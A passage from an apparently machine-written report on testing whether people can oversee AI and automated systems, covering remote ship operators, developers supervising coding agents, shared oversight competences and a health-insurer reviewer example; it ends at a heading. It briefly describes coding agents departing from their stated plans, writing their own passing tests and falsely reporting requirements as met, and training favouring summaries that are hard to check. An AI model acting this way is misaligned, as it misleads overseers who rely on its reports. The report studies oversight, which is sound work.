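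The case also cannot show whether independent raters would agree. Disagreement seems likely, because the standard relies on qualified experts to tailor its specifications and judge whether a project has met them. One expert might accept the level 5 test of the alarm display with 12 operators, while another might insist on more ships, more alarms or less experienced users. If one awards level 5 and the other level 4, a manager who sees only the number could approve or delay the project depending on which expert she hired. Two teams could measure the disagreement by rating the same documents separately.

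### When the AI changes

A rating applies only to the version the developers tested. This is a serious limit for AI systems, because an update can change how the software behaves without changing what the operator sees on screen. Suppose a new collision-avoidance model turns later than the old one, though still safely. An operator used to the old model may think the new one has missed a vessel and take over unnecessarily. After several unnecessary takeovers, she may learn to wait, even when the model really has missed a vessel.

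The IMO's code calls for a new survey after major changes, which may include software updates that affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. Companies should also re-evaluate their description of how the ship operates whenever hardware or software changes. A retrained model could pass every compatibility check and still surprise its operators, so the company would have to repeat some of the tests from levels 6 to 8 with operators used to the old version, and tell them what had changed.

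In Johnsen and Aminoff's ferry assessment, the team planned to measure operators' workload and situation awareness, as well as how accurately they understand the automation and how much they rely on it. The last two measures seem well suited to AI. Tests of an alarm display should include vessels that the AI fails to detect, as well as correct and false alarms, much as airports test screeners with fictional bombs.

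Johnsen and Aminoff also see the scale as a way to prepare for the EU AI Act, and think autonomous ferries may count as high-risk systems. Where the Act applies, a provider could use the test reports as evidence that people can oversee the system as Article 14 requires. The reports would help much less with Article 26(2), which requires the deployer to assign competent people, because the scale excludes operator competence.

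### A ready system and an unready operator

A system can earn a high rating even if some operators perform poorly, because the rating describes how the group performed. Suppose 20 representative operators each face ten simulated emergencies, and together they handle 180 of the 200 correctly. That 90% success rate might meet the system's exit criterion. But 16 operators may have handled all ten emergencies correctly while the other four handled only five each. In that case, the display works well for most people, but those four are not ready to use it on their own.

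An operator who did well in the test may also be unready on a particular night. She may have slept only three hours, or returned from six months' leave to a display that has changed twice. The system's rating would stay at level 9 in both cases.

The reverse happens when a capable operator has to use a poor system. An experienced captain may hold every certificate and still acknowledge the wrong ship's alarm, because the display lists alarms from all three ships together in the order they arrived. More training might teach her to double-check the ship's name, but that would add seconds to her response to every alarm for as long as the display stayed in use.

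Breaking down the results by person and by scenario can help to separate these problems. In the example of the 20 operators, the failures clustered in four people, which points to selection or training. Suppose instead that all 20 failures had occurred in one scenario, in which every operator missed the alarm. The success rate would still be 90%, but the developers should find out what is wrong with the alarm before considering retraining.

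## Developers who supervise coding agents

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program that takes a task in ordinary language and then writes, runs and corrects code with little further help. The developer who assigns the task usually also supervises the agent. Unlike an X-ray screener, who isn't waiting for the bags she checks, the developer wants the work finished quickly, which conflicts with her responsibility for finding errors in it.

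### Where a developer can step in

Suppose a developer assigns an agent to change a gym's billing software so that it subtracts refunds from members' totals. The agent works by making tool calls, which are requests to use other programs, for instance to search files or run a command.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Loads standing instructions and permissions | Write the instructions; forbid certain commands, such as deleting files |
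| Plan | Reads the existing code and proposes steps | Question, change or reject the plan |
| Tool calls | Asks to run commands or install software | Approve or refuse each request, or let the agent proceed without asking |
| Edits and tests | Changes the billing code, runs tests and tries again if they fail | Watch, interrupt or take over |
| Handover | Summarises the work and shows which lines changed | Read the code, run her own tests, ask for corrections or discard the work |

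The developer's oversight role can change during a single job. If she lets the agent run commands without her approval, she is on the loop while it works. She is back in the loop at the end if no code reaches the gym's live system until she accepts it.

A coding agent can do harm while it works, for example by deleting a membership database. It can also work without incident and deliver billing code that ignores refunds. Approving the agent's commands guards against the deletion but does little to catch the billing error, because a request to edit the billing file looks the same whether or not the edit is correct. A developer can be careful when approving commands but careless when reviewing the finished code, or the reverse.

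### What 17 developers said they do

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use agents at work, most of them with at least seven years of programming experience. Much of their oversight took place before the agent wrote anything. Some maintained a file of instructions about the project, while others kept the default settings. Many worked on the plan, breaking a job into small pieces so that each change would touch only a few files. One wrote the most important lines himself when the agent repeatedly failed to do what he wanted.

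The developers rarely watched the agent work. Those who did relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through a task was unreliable, and one developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

Most of the checking happened at handover, and it was hard. Developers found code slower to read when they had not written it, and each correction could change something elsewhere, so they had to review everything again. They adopted four shortcuts:

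- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. An agent can write a sound plan for refunds and then not follow it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right. A test reveals nothing about cases it leaves out, and sometimes the agent had written the tests.
- They skimmed summaries, file names and the agent's stated reasoning, where a missing minus sign would not show.
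- They trusted the agent in unfamiliar territory, where they were least able to check it. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is fair, since reading every line can cancel out the time the agent saved, and some developers did read every line when other people depended on the software. But the shortcuts can still be unreliable, and interviews can't measure how many defects each one misses. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers, and they tended to give agents small tasks. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so the findings may not apply to developers who now leave agents working for hours.

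### Thirty-six programmers and six silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment that measured what people catch when they check a coding agent's work. In it, 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the supplied checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The code had to pass the checks before participants could hand it over, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

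| Task | Silent defect | Found and fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 |
| Build class attendance lists | Omits members from every class after their first | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
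| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 |
| Total members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues measured oversight in three ways to find out why participants missed the rest. "Perceived" oversight was each participant's rating, from 1 to 5, of how thoroughly she had checked the code and how confident she was that it met the requirements. "Behavioural" oversight was what she visibly did, such as inspecting code or running extra tests. "Effective" oversight was whether she fixed the defect.

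In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 they did only something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they tested a risk related to the requirements, and 35 of those tests could have revealed the defect. Participants misread the evidence in five of these 35 cases, and in four more they recognised the defect but did not fix it. They fixed the defect in the remaining 26, and fixed two other defects without a targeted test.

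In the refund task, a developer who tests the code with a cancelled charge will see the right total even though the code is wrong. If she enters a €50 charge and a €50 refund, the total should be zero, so a result of €50 exposes the defect. To choose that test, she must first consider that the code might mishandle refunds.

Participants were almost as confident when they left a silent defect unresolved as when they fixed it. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 unresolved cases. In the first half of the experiment, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. They probably based their confidence on plausible code and passing checks, which were present either way. One participant said he assumed the solution was correct when the checks and test cases passed. Asking developers whether they are sure about the code is therefore a poor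 test of their oversight.

Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more informative, but mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, so an employer could not use them to rank developers. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though they probably spent some of the extra time fixing the defect. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably indicate success.

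Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so employers shouldn't assume that frequent users are good supervisors.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. Their success rate then rose from 28% to 51%, mostly because they were better at aiming their tests and interpreting the results. The feedback may have taught them something, but it may also have made them expect traps. A visible failure seemed to have a similar, brief effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.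 Some extra suspicion after a failure may be sensible, since an exploratory analysis in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents' earlier errors helped predict later ones.

The 39% is not a general detection rate for developers, because the tasks were short, the stakes were low, and two-thirds of the agent's solutions were wrong in some way. Detection also ranged from 1 in 12 to 9 in 12, so the result depends heavily on the choice of defects. Dissanayake and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the tasks with correct code, so it is unclear whether the people who caught more defects also spoiled more correct code.

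### Helping people find errors in an agent's record

If people miss errors because an agent's work is hard to follow, a better display might help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using a web-browsing agent that produces a trace, or record, of its plan, actions and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

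In the first, participants used the ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, which only three participants noticed.

The researchers then compared summaries of finished work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough, but participants' explanations support it. They often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, much as the developers in the interviews trusted a reasonable plan.

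For the last study, the researchers built an interface that listed requirements and assumptions and linked each to the relevant part of the trace. Participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the ordinary trace for four and the new interface for the other four. The last column gives the difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g), where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

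| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgments out of 48. The time saving is also uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval includes zero, and the interval for the increase in people's confidence barely excludes zero. The combination is still worrying because the interface may have made people more confident in their mistakes without greatly reducing the number they made. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside each requirement are responsible. The interface showed a tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement.

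### What approval rates can and cannot show

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, has published the most detailed figures on how people supervise a coding agent in ordinary use. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% among people with 750 sessions behind them. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

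Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving every step and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions doesn't prove that they watch more closely. Users on automatic approval have to interrupt to stop a bad command that they could otherwise have refused at the approval step. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude sorted the reasons into categories, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking the underlying sessions by hand.

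Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of plans. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them.

An approval rate cannot show whether a developer detects dangerous commands, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous. A rejected plan does not show that the developer found an error either, since she may have wanted a different design. Anyone measuring detection must know in advance which requests should be refused, as with AESIA's forced errors.

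Anthropic also commissioned an experiment that meets this condition. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue so far, though some of the decline may have another cause. People who click quickly get through more requests, so the group that reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. The testers also had none of their own files to lose in the test environment, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

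Anthropic published these figures to support a product change that replaces most permission requests with an automated check, so independent replication would be valuable. The change moves many developers from in the loop to on the loop while the agent works. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, but its experiment suggests that many would do this badly.

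### Does supervising agents wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time: "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument about automated plants to software. Developers who use an agent write less code themselves and approve a lot of routine work, so they get less practice using the attention, understanding and skill they need to supervise the agent.

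Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that was absent from the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Companies can train agents on signals from their users, including approvals. A tired developer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If the company treats her approval as a sign of good work, training may favour such summaries, which would make the next version of the agent harder to check.

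The evidence for these claims varies a lot, and much of it does not come from agents.

| Claim | Evidence from agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People stop reading repeated requests | Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session | Clinicians' fatigue with repeated alerts |
| Developers lose touch with the code they review | Accounts in interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues | Older studies of operators who monitor automation |
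| Skill fades over months | Users' own accounts | Older automation; the fall in detection at Polish colonoscopy centres |
| Careless approvals produce agents that are harder to check | None cited by Mitchell and colleagues | Chatbot users' preference for models that agree with them |

The evidence for decline within a session is reasonably good, but long-term loss of skill among developers is still mostly an inference. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that does not measure whether anyone became worse at finding errors. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, frequent users of agents did no worse than others. With 36 participants, that result can't rule out a loss of skill. The question deserves a long-term study because even a slow decline could add up when, according to Anthropic, Claude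 Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that agent makers and employers could adopt. An agent could have the developer write down her own approach before it shows its plan, or ask what an approval depends on before it takes a consequential step. It could ask for her input only on decisions that need judgment, and present related changes together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly code without AI and stop rewarding sheer volume of output. They could also plant errors in the agent's work and, when a developer misses one, give her a break, a different task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that testing developers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well. They did not test the remedies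 together, and some could work against each other, since extra questions at every step would add to the fatigue that breaks are meant to relieve.

One of the three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that a person has to follow as they happen. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects. The objection still has some force, because participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved within a single session once they had seen their results. In ordinary work, however, developers seldom get a list of the defects they missed.

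Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs can help, but reject the objection that these will solve the problem. They argue that explanations can also create unwarranted trust and that no display can fix a tiring schedule. The browser study supports their point about unwarranted trust.

The last objection is that agents will become so reliable at doing what people intend that nobody will need to supervise them. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on progress nobody has demonstrated. Training on human ratings won't produce that reliability if the raters are no longer paying attention. This is a good reason to keep working on oversight now, though it doesn't show how much supervision future agents will need.

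### What a readiness test would have to contain

A test for this role would have to cover both dangerous commands and defective code. For commands, the developer would review the agent's requests during a long session in a safe copy of her usual environment. Most requests would be ordinary, but a dangerous one would appear at an unpredictable point, sometimes after more than 50 others. If she normally lets the agent run without approval, the test should instead measure whether she notices the problem and interrupts the agent in time.

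To test a developer's oversight of coding agents, an examiner would have her review finished work that passes its supplied tests. Some of it would contain silent defects, including places where the agent departed from a sensible plan, and some would be correct, so that the examiner could calculate her false-alarm rate. To get full credit, she would have to produce an input that exposes the defect and then repair it. The examiner would record each step to see whether she never thought of the risk, misread the evidence or could not write the correction, because each failure calls for different training.

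The examiner would need to try out the defects on other developers first, because the ignored refund is much easier to catch than the back-to-back classes. The code should also be in the languages the developer being tested will supervise at work, because a Python expert may be a poor judge of Go. Visible failures shouldn't come just before the silent defects, since they may put her on guard.

Neither Dhanorkar and colleagues nor Mitchell and colleagues describe an employer or certifying body that offers such a test, although companies may run their own without publishing them. The two experiments show that both halves of the test are practical, but neither included enough errors to certify an individual. Anthropic's testers each faced one dangerous command, and each participant in *Looks Fine to Me* faced two silent defects.

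## What the cases share, where they differ, and which competences follow

A developer reading an agent's code and a driver watching a test car both have to notice when an automated system goes wrong, but their jobs have little else in common. The table compares the seven cases. The first row, on the EU AI Act, is broader than the rest because the Act covers many jobs.

| Case | Time to act | How often the system errs | Whether the truth comes out | What the operator can do | Who tests readiness |
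|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers under the EU AI Act | Seconds to days | Varies by system | Varies by system | Disregard, override, reverse or stop | Nobody has to |
| Reviewers of decisions about people | Minutes or longer | Employers seldom know | Rarely for people wrongly refused | Confirm or change the decision | Nobody has to |
| Safety drivers | Two or three seconds | Rarely on most drives | Usually at once | Brake or steer | The company, with its own pass mark |
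| X-ray screeners | Seconds per bag | Almost every explosives alarm is false | At once for fictional threats, hardly ever for missed real ones | Clear the bag or have it searched | A public authority, and often the airport during work |
| Physicians | Seconds to minutes | Varies by product | Often months or years later | Overrule the AI or order more tests | Medical examiners, but seldom on AI errors |
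| Remote ship operators | Often minutes | Too little experience to say | Usually during the voyage | Take control or change the ship's course | Certifiers, under a voluntary scheme |
| Developers | Seconds for a command, hours for a review | Varies by task | Sometimes never for silent defects | Refuse, interrupt, correct or discard | No published standard test |

Testing is most developed in transport, where a failure can cause a public disaster. A wrong loan refusal or a missed tumour usually harms one person, which may be why nobody has built a comparable system for the people who check those decisions. But testing is arguably most useful where mistakes are seldom discovered, because operators there learn little from ordinary work about what they miss. Airports address this by inserting known threats, and a lender could do something similar with old applications in which it has since found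 mistakes.

The time available changes what an operator needs to be good at. A safety driver has no time to look anything up, so she depends on attention and quick recognition. A loan officer can ask for another document, and much of her skill is knowing which one to ask for.

### Six competences

Despite these differences, the failures in the seven cases point to the same six competences. The table shows what each could look like in a loan officer whose scoring software does badly with seasonal income.

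| Competence | Behaviour that would show it |
|---|---|
| Domain skill without the AI | She reaches sound decisions on applications whose scores she cannot see |
| Knowledge of how this system fails | She picks out the new applications that the software is likely to misjudge, and explains why |
| Choosing what evidence to check | She asks for a full year's accounts, which could prove the score wrong, instead of rereading the summary |
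| Judging her own certainty | She is right more often when she says she is sure than when she says she is unsure |
| Intervening and escalating | She corrects the decision before the refusal goes out, or passes it to a colleague with the reason for her doubt |
| Resisting pressure to approve | She rejects faulty recommendations as often on a busy afternoon as on a quiet one |

Published accounts of working with AI support much of this list, though often in terms that are harder to test. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* calls for "calibrated trust" and an accurate mental model of the AI's abilities and limitations. Since an examiner cannot observe trust directly, she can instead check which advice the loan officer accepts.

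*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a more practical definition, in which people rely on AI appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. An officer who spots a bad score but approves it anyway meets only the first condition. She needs practice in intervening, or protection from whoever is pressing her to approve, rather than another lesson on how the software works.

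*The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* describes how clinicians may seek or follow AI input even when it adds nothing, a fault that the list covers less well. Recognising when not to consult the system matters more for a physician with an optional chatbot than for a screener whose machine analyses every bag.

### Why domain skill is not enough

An operator who can't do the job without the AI has little basis for correcting it, but being good at the job doesn't make her good at overseeing the system. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on decisions about tutoring. Expertise gave the tutors some protection. When participants saw only an AI label and that label was wrong, the tutors answered incorrectly 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the lay participants. Both groups did better without AI suggestions.

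*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that teams' skill at answering questions did not predict their skill at using AI advice. Middling teams were best at balancing accepting good advice with rejecting bad advice. One strong team rejected too much good advice, while one weak team accepted too much bad advice. Overall, teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them on 1.7% of the questions they had initially answered correctly.

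These error rates are low, but they rose sharply when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer. In those cases, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time. An operator with two AI systems may therefore treat one system's agreement as a second opinion when that system has only made the same mistake she has.

### What practice with failures teaches

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* reports a 2008 experiment by the Berlin psychologists Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey on whether experiencing a system's failures makes people check it more carefully. In the experiment, 23 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but had to click to see each one.

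All participants first learned to find faults without the aid, and the researchers then warned them that it could fail. During training, one group also experienced two failures, in which the aid raised no alarm for a real fault, while the other group trained with an aid that worked perfectly. Both groups then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

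| | Warned only | Warned and trained on missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm in time | 80% | 18.2% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm in time | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The group trained on missed alarms handled the first one much better than the group that had received only a warning. By the second missed alarm, the warned group had caught up, apparently because the first had taught them the same lesson. Trainers can therefore use simulated failures to teach it before a mistake can hurt anyone.

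The training did not help with the wrong diagnosis, which 74% of all participants followed, with almost no difference between the groups. Participants who had learned that the aid could miss a problem did not become more careful when it reported one. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise, participants trained on wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only received a warning, but they did not check more when the aid reported nothing.

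Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, tested the effect of practice with wrong diagnoses on a larger group. All 88 participants were engineering students who had passed a test of finding faults without the aid. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. When it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 followed it (4.5%), compared with 9 of the other 44 (20.4%). Whether the aid had given 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference.

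The participants in this experiment also followed wrong advice much less often than the 74% in the earlier one. Having to pass a skills test may have contributed, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

Of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Four of the five seem to have looked at it without properly taking it in. A record of an operator opening the right file is therefore weak evidence that she checked it. Reichenbach and colleagues also asked participants what they had seen, and an examiner could likewise ask the loan officer to explain what the accounts showed.

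*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The Berlin experiments fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", because some participants still followed bad advice after experiencing a failure. But they also show that the right practice can greatly reduce such errors, at least among students over a few hours. Neither experiment shows whether the benefit lasts for months.

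It is also unclear how well these results apply to current AI. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) argue in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* that generative AI lies outside the conditions in which researchers developed automation theory, and they leave open whether the known effects will persist, grow or change. No one seems to have published a replication of the Berlin training experiments with a current AI system. In the closest result from the earlier cases, programmers caught more silent defects after seeing how their own solutions performed, but the study had no comparison group without feedback.

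Failure training may be harder to design for a chatbot than for the spacecraft aid, which could fail in only a few ways. A chatbot can misread a question, invent a source or make an arithmetic mistake, and practice with one of these errors may not prepare people for the others.

### Measuring certainty and resistance to pressure

Researchers often measure how well people monitor their own thinking by asking them. *Human-Centered AI Metacognition* uses questionnaires in which people rate statements about themselves, such as that they check task goals "every now and then" when working with an AI. Such questionnaires can be useful in research, and people may answer them consistently, but they are a poor basis for authorising an operator because the recruiters, lenders and developers in earlier sections had little insight into how much the AI had influenced them or whether their checks had worked.

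An examiner can instead compare an operator's stated certainty with her results. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications. She says she is sure about 60 and gets 57 right, and says she is unsure about 40 and gets 26 right. Of her 17 mistakes, 14 are among the cases she marked as unsure. Her employer could send those 40 to a second reviewer, who might correct most of her mistakes. If a colleague also makes 17 mistakes but says she is sure about every case, the employer can't use her stated certainty to choose which cases to recheck.

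Resistance to pressure is harder to test fairly. An examiner could give the officer similar cases on a quiet day and a busy one, then compare how many faulty recommendations she rejects. If she rejects fewer on the busy day, she may need practice, or the queue may be too long for anyone. The employer should not use a good result to justify keeping the pressure on.

### What no operator can supply

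Operators also depend on conditions they don't control, including enough time, real authority, a usable interface and a manageable workload. The six competences therefore cover only part of what Sterz and colleagues require for effective oversight, because skill alone does not give an operator causal power over the system.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives examples of the design and organisational causes. Interfaces that make accepting an answer effortless, and organisations that treat AI as authoritative, can give people the impression that checking is unnecessary or impossible.

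What the interface shows can affect an operator's judgment even when she receives only the difficult cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received 122 low-confidence items, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them. Seeing the AI's output helped people when it was correct, but when it was wrong, they adopted its answer more often than not. Showing the output therefore made human judgment less independent in the cases where it was most needed. An operator can't fix this if the output is already on her screen when she opens the case.

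In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people with backgrounds in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that graded student tests. In four workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check the grades of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for errors based on the AI's known weaknesses, concentrate on borderline cases, or choose tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The first two are sensible ways to use limited time, but the third could miss the hardest errors.

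Participants then said they needed an oversight interface that would help them understand their role clearly, see how the AI reached its decisions, contribute meaningfully to the work, and have contact with other overseers and the AI. Faas and colleagues derived twelve design considerations for oversight interfaces by combining these needs with a theory of work design, which holds that good work should be stimulating, build mastery, allow autonomy, connect people and make tolerable demands.

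The workshop findings are a useful check on the list of competences because they add motivation, which a skills test can easily miss. A capable loan officer may stop looking for errors if her corrections never seem to change anything. But the workshops recorded what participants wanted and found satisfying. They did not establish that an interface designed around these considerations would help people catch more errors.

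### What can be standard, and what cannot

The six competences could be the same in every sector, and so could the requirement to state each one as observable behaviour. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of a decade of research on people working with AI, finds that problems such as coordination and trust recur across industries, which supports a common starting point. But a person who has solved these problems in one job may not be able to solve them in another. An X-ray screener, for example, knows about rare targets and false alarms but would be unprepared to review a loan.

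The domain skill an operator needs depends on her role, as do the evidence she should check, the time she has, the errors that matter most and the people to whom she can escalate a case. Her knowledge of failures and controls must be specific to the system. The Berlin experiments suggest that it should also cover each of the system's functions, because practice with missed alarms did not protect people from wrong diagnoses. Passing a test on one kind of failure therefore does not show that an operator can handle another.

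Suppose a radiologist moves to a hospital that uses different mammography software. She keeps her ability to read mammograms and may keep her habit of forming her own opinion before seeing the software's. Her knowledge of the old software's weaknesses may mislead her, for example if it often missed small tumours near the chest wall and the new software misses a different kind. The new hospital could accept recent evidence of her reading skill and test her only on the new system's errors. It would also need to brief her on the AI's role, scope and known limitations. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* recommends such a briefing before simulation exercises. Hospitals could share a format for the briefing, but each product would need its own content.

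A software update raises the same problem even when no one changes jobs. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) makes recommendations to American national security agencies covering the whole life of an AI system, including maintenance and "technical refresh". Operators should be retested after an update that could change the system's errors, but only on the parts of the test that depend on the system. Leaving out the radiologist's basic reading skill would make frequent retesting more practical.

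## Designing a standard readiness test: a worked example

The test below is for a reviewer at a fictional health insurer. An AI system reads each claim, applies the customer's policy and drafts a decision to pay, pay in part or refuse. The reviewer is in the loop because no draft reaches the customer without her approval. If she rejects a draft, she writes what the decision should be, and a senior colleague settles the case. She is one of eight reviewers, who together handle 10,000 drafts a month at about five minutes each. The staffing, times and thresholds are illustrative, and a real insurer would have to set its own.

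The role is realistic. According to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), Iowa has barred insurers since July 2026 from using AI as the sole basis for denying a treatment request on grounds of medical necessity. From January 2027, Georgia will not let an AI system issue a refusal until a person has reviewed the case with a clinical peer taking part. An insurer can follow these rules and still not know how many wrong drafts its reviewers approve. In this example, a doctor handles refusals on medical grounds, and the reviewer checks coverage and amounts.

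### What counts as a harmful error

Here a draft contains a harmful error if it refuses something the policy covers or gets the payment wrong by more than $50 in either direction. A wrong reason or deadline also counts if it could cause the customer to lose or miss an appeal, but clumsy wording does not count.

Even with a definition, experts may disagree about particular cases. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten annotators judged whether each of 50 decisions by clinical AI systems contained an error. Their agreement was 0.28 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On whether the potential harm was at least moderate, their agreement was 0.16. The study had already classed all 50 decisions as errors, and kappa tends to be low when nearly all items belong to one class. A mixture of good and bad decisions might therefore have produced better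 agreement, but one expert's opinion is still not a safe answer key.

Three senior staff each judge every test file separately, discuss their disagreements and drop any file they still disagree on. This keeps the reviewer from failing over a matter of opinion, but it also makes the test somewhat easier than her job, where she can't drop disputed files.

Discrimination is even harder to test for. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether an overseer in hiring would have to adopt the provider's interpretation of fairness. If the accepted answer can change, nobody can confidently score an overseer against it. This test therefore leaves discrimination out, and the insurer checks for it separately, for instance with pairs of files that differ only in the customer's nationality.

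### What the reviewer has to do

Suppose a customer claims for eight physiotherapy sessions at $90 each, and the AI drafts a payment of $720. The arithmetic is right, so the draft looks fine on its own. But the policy covers six sessions a year, and the claims history shows that the customer has already used two. Only four remain, so the correct payment is $360.

To catch this error, the reviewer has to open the policy and the claims history, notice the limit and work out the right amount. A test that showed her only the draft would not measure whether she can do this. She should get credit for a detection only if she rejects the draft, names the problem and gives the correct decision.

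The analysis should also establish how long a proper check takes. IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI* reports that AI sometimes reduces insurance tasks that took 30 to 60 minutes to two or three minutes. If checking a physiotherapy claim takes five minutes and the reviewer has three, testing the reviewer will not fix the lack of time.

Test designers also need to know whether the reviewer looks at the claim before or after she sees the draft. The Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) would have required a qualified person to analyse the facts and the policy independently of the AI and to check its output for accuracy. The bill passed the House but failed in the Senate. An Oklahoma bill described in Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* would require human review but no independent judgment. A reviewer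 may do well under one procedure and badly under the other, so the test has to use the same procedure as her job.

### Collecting real errors

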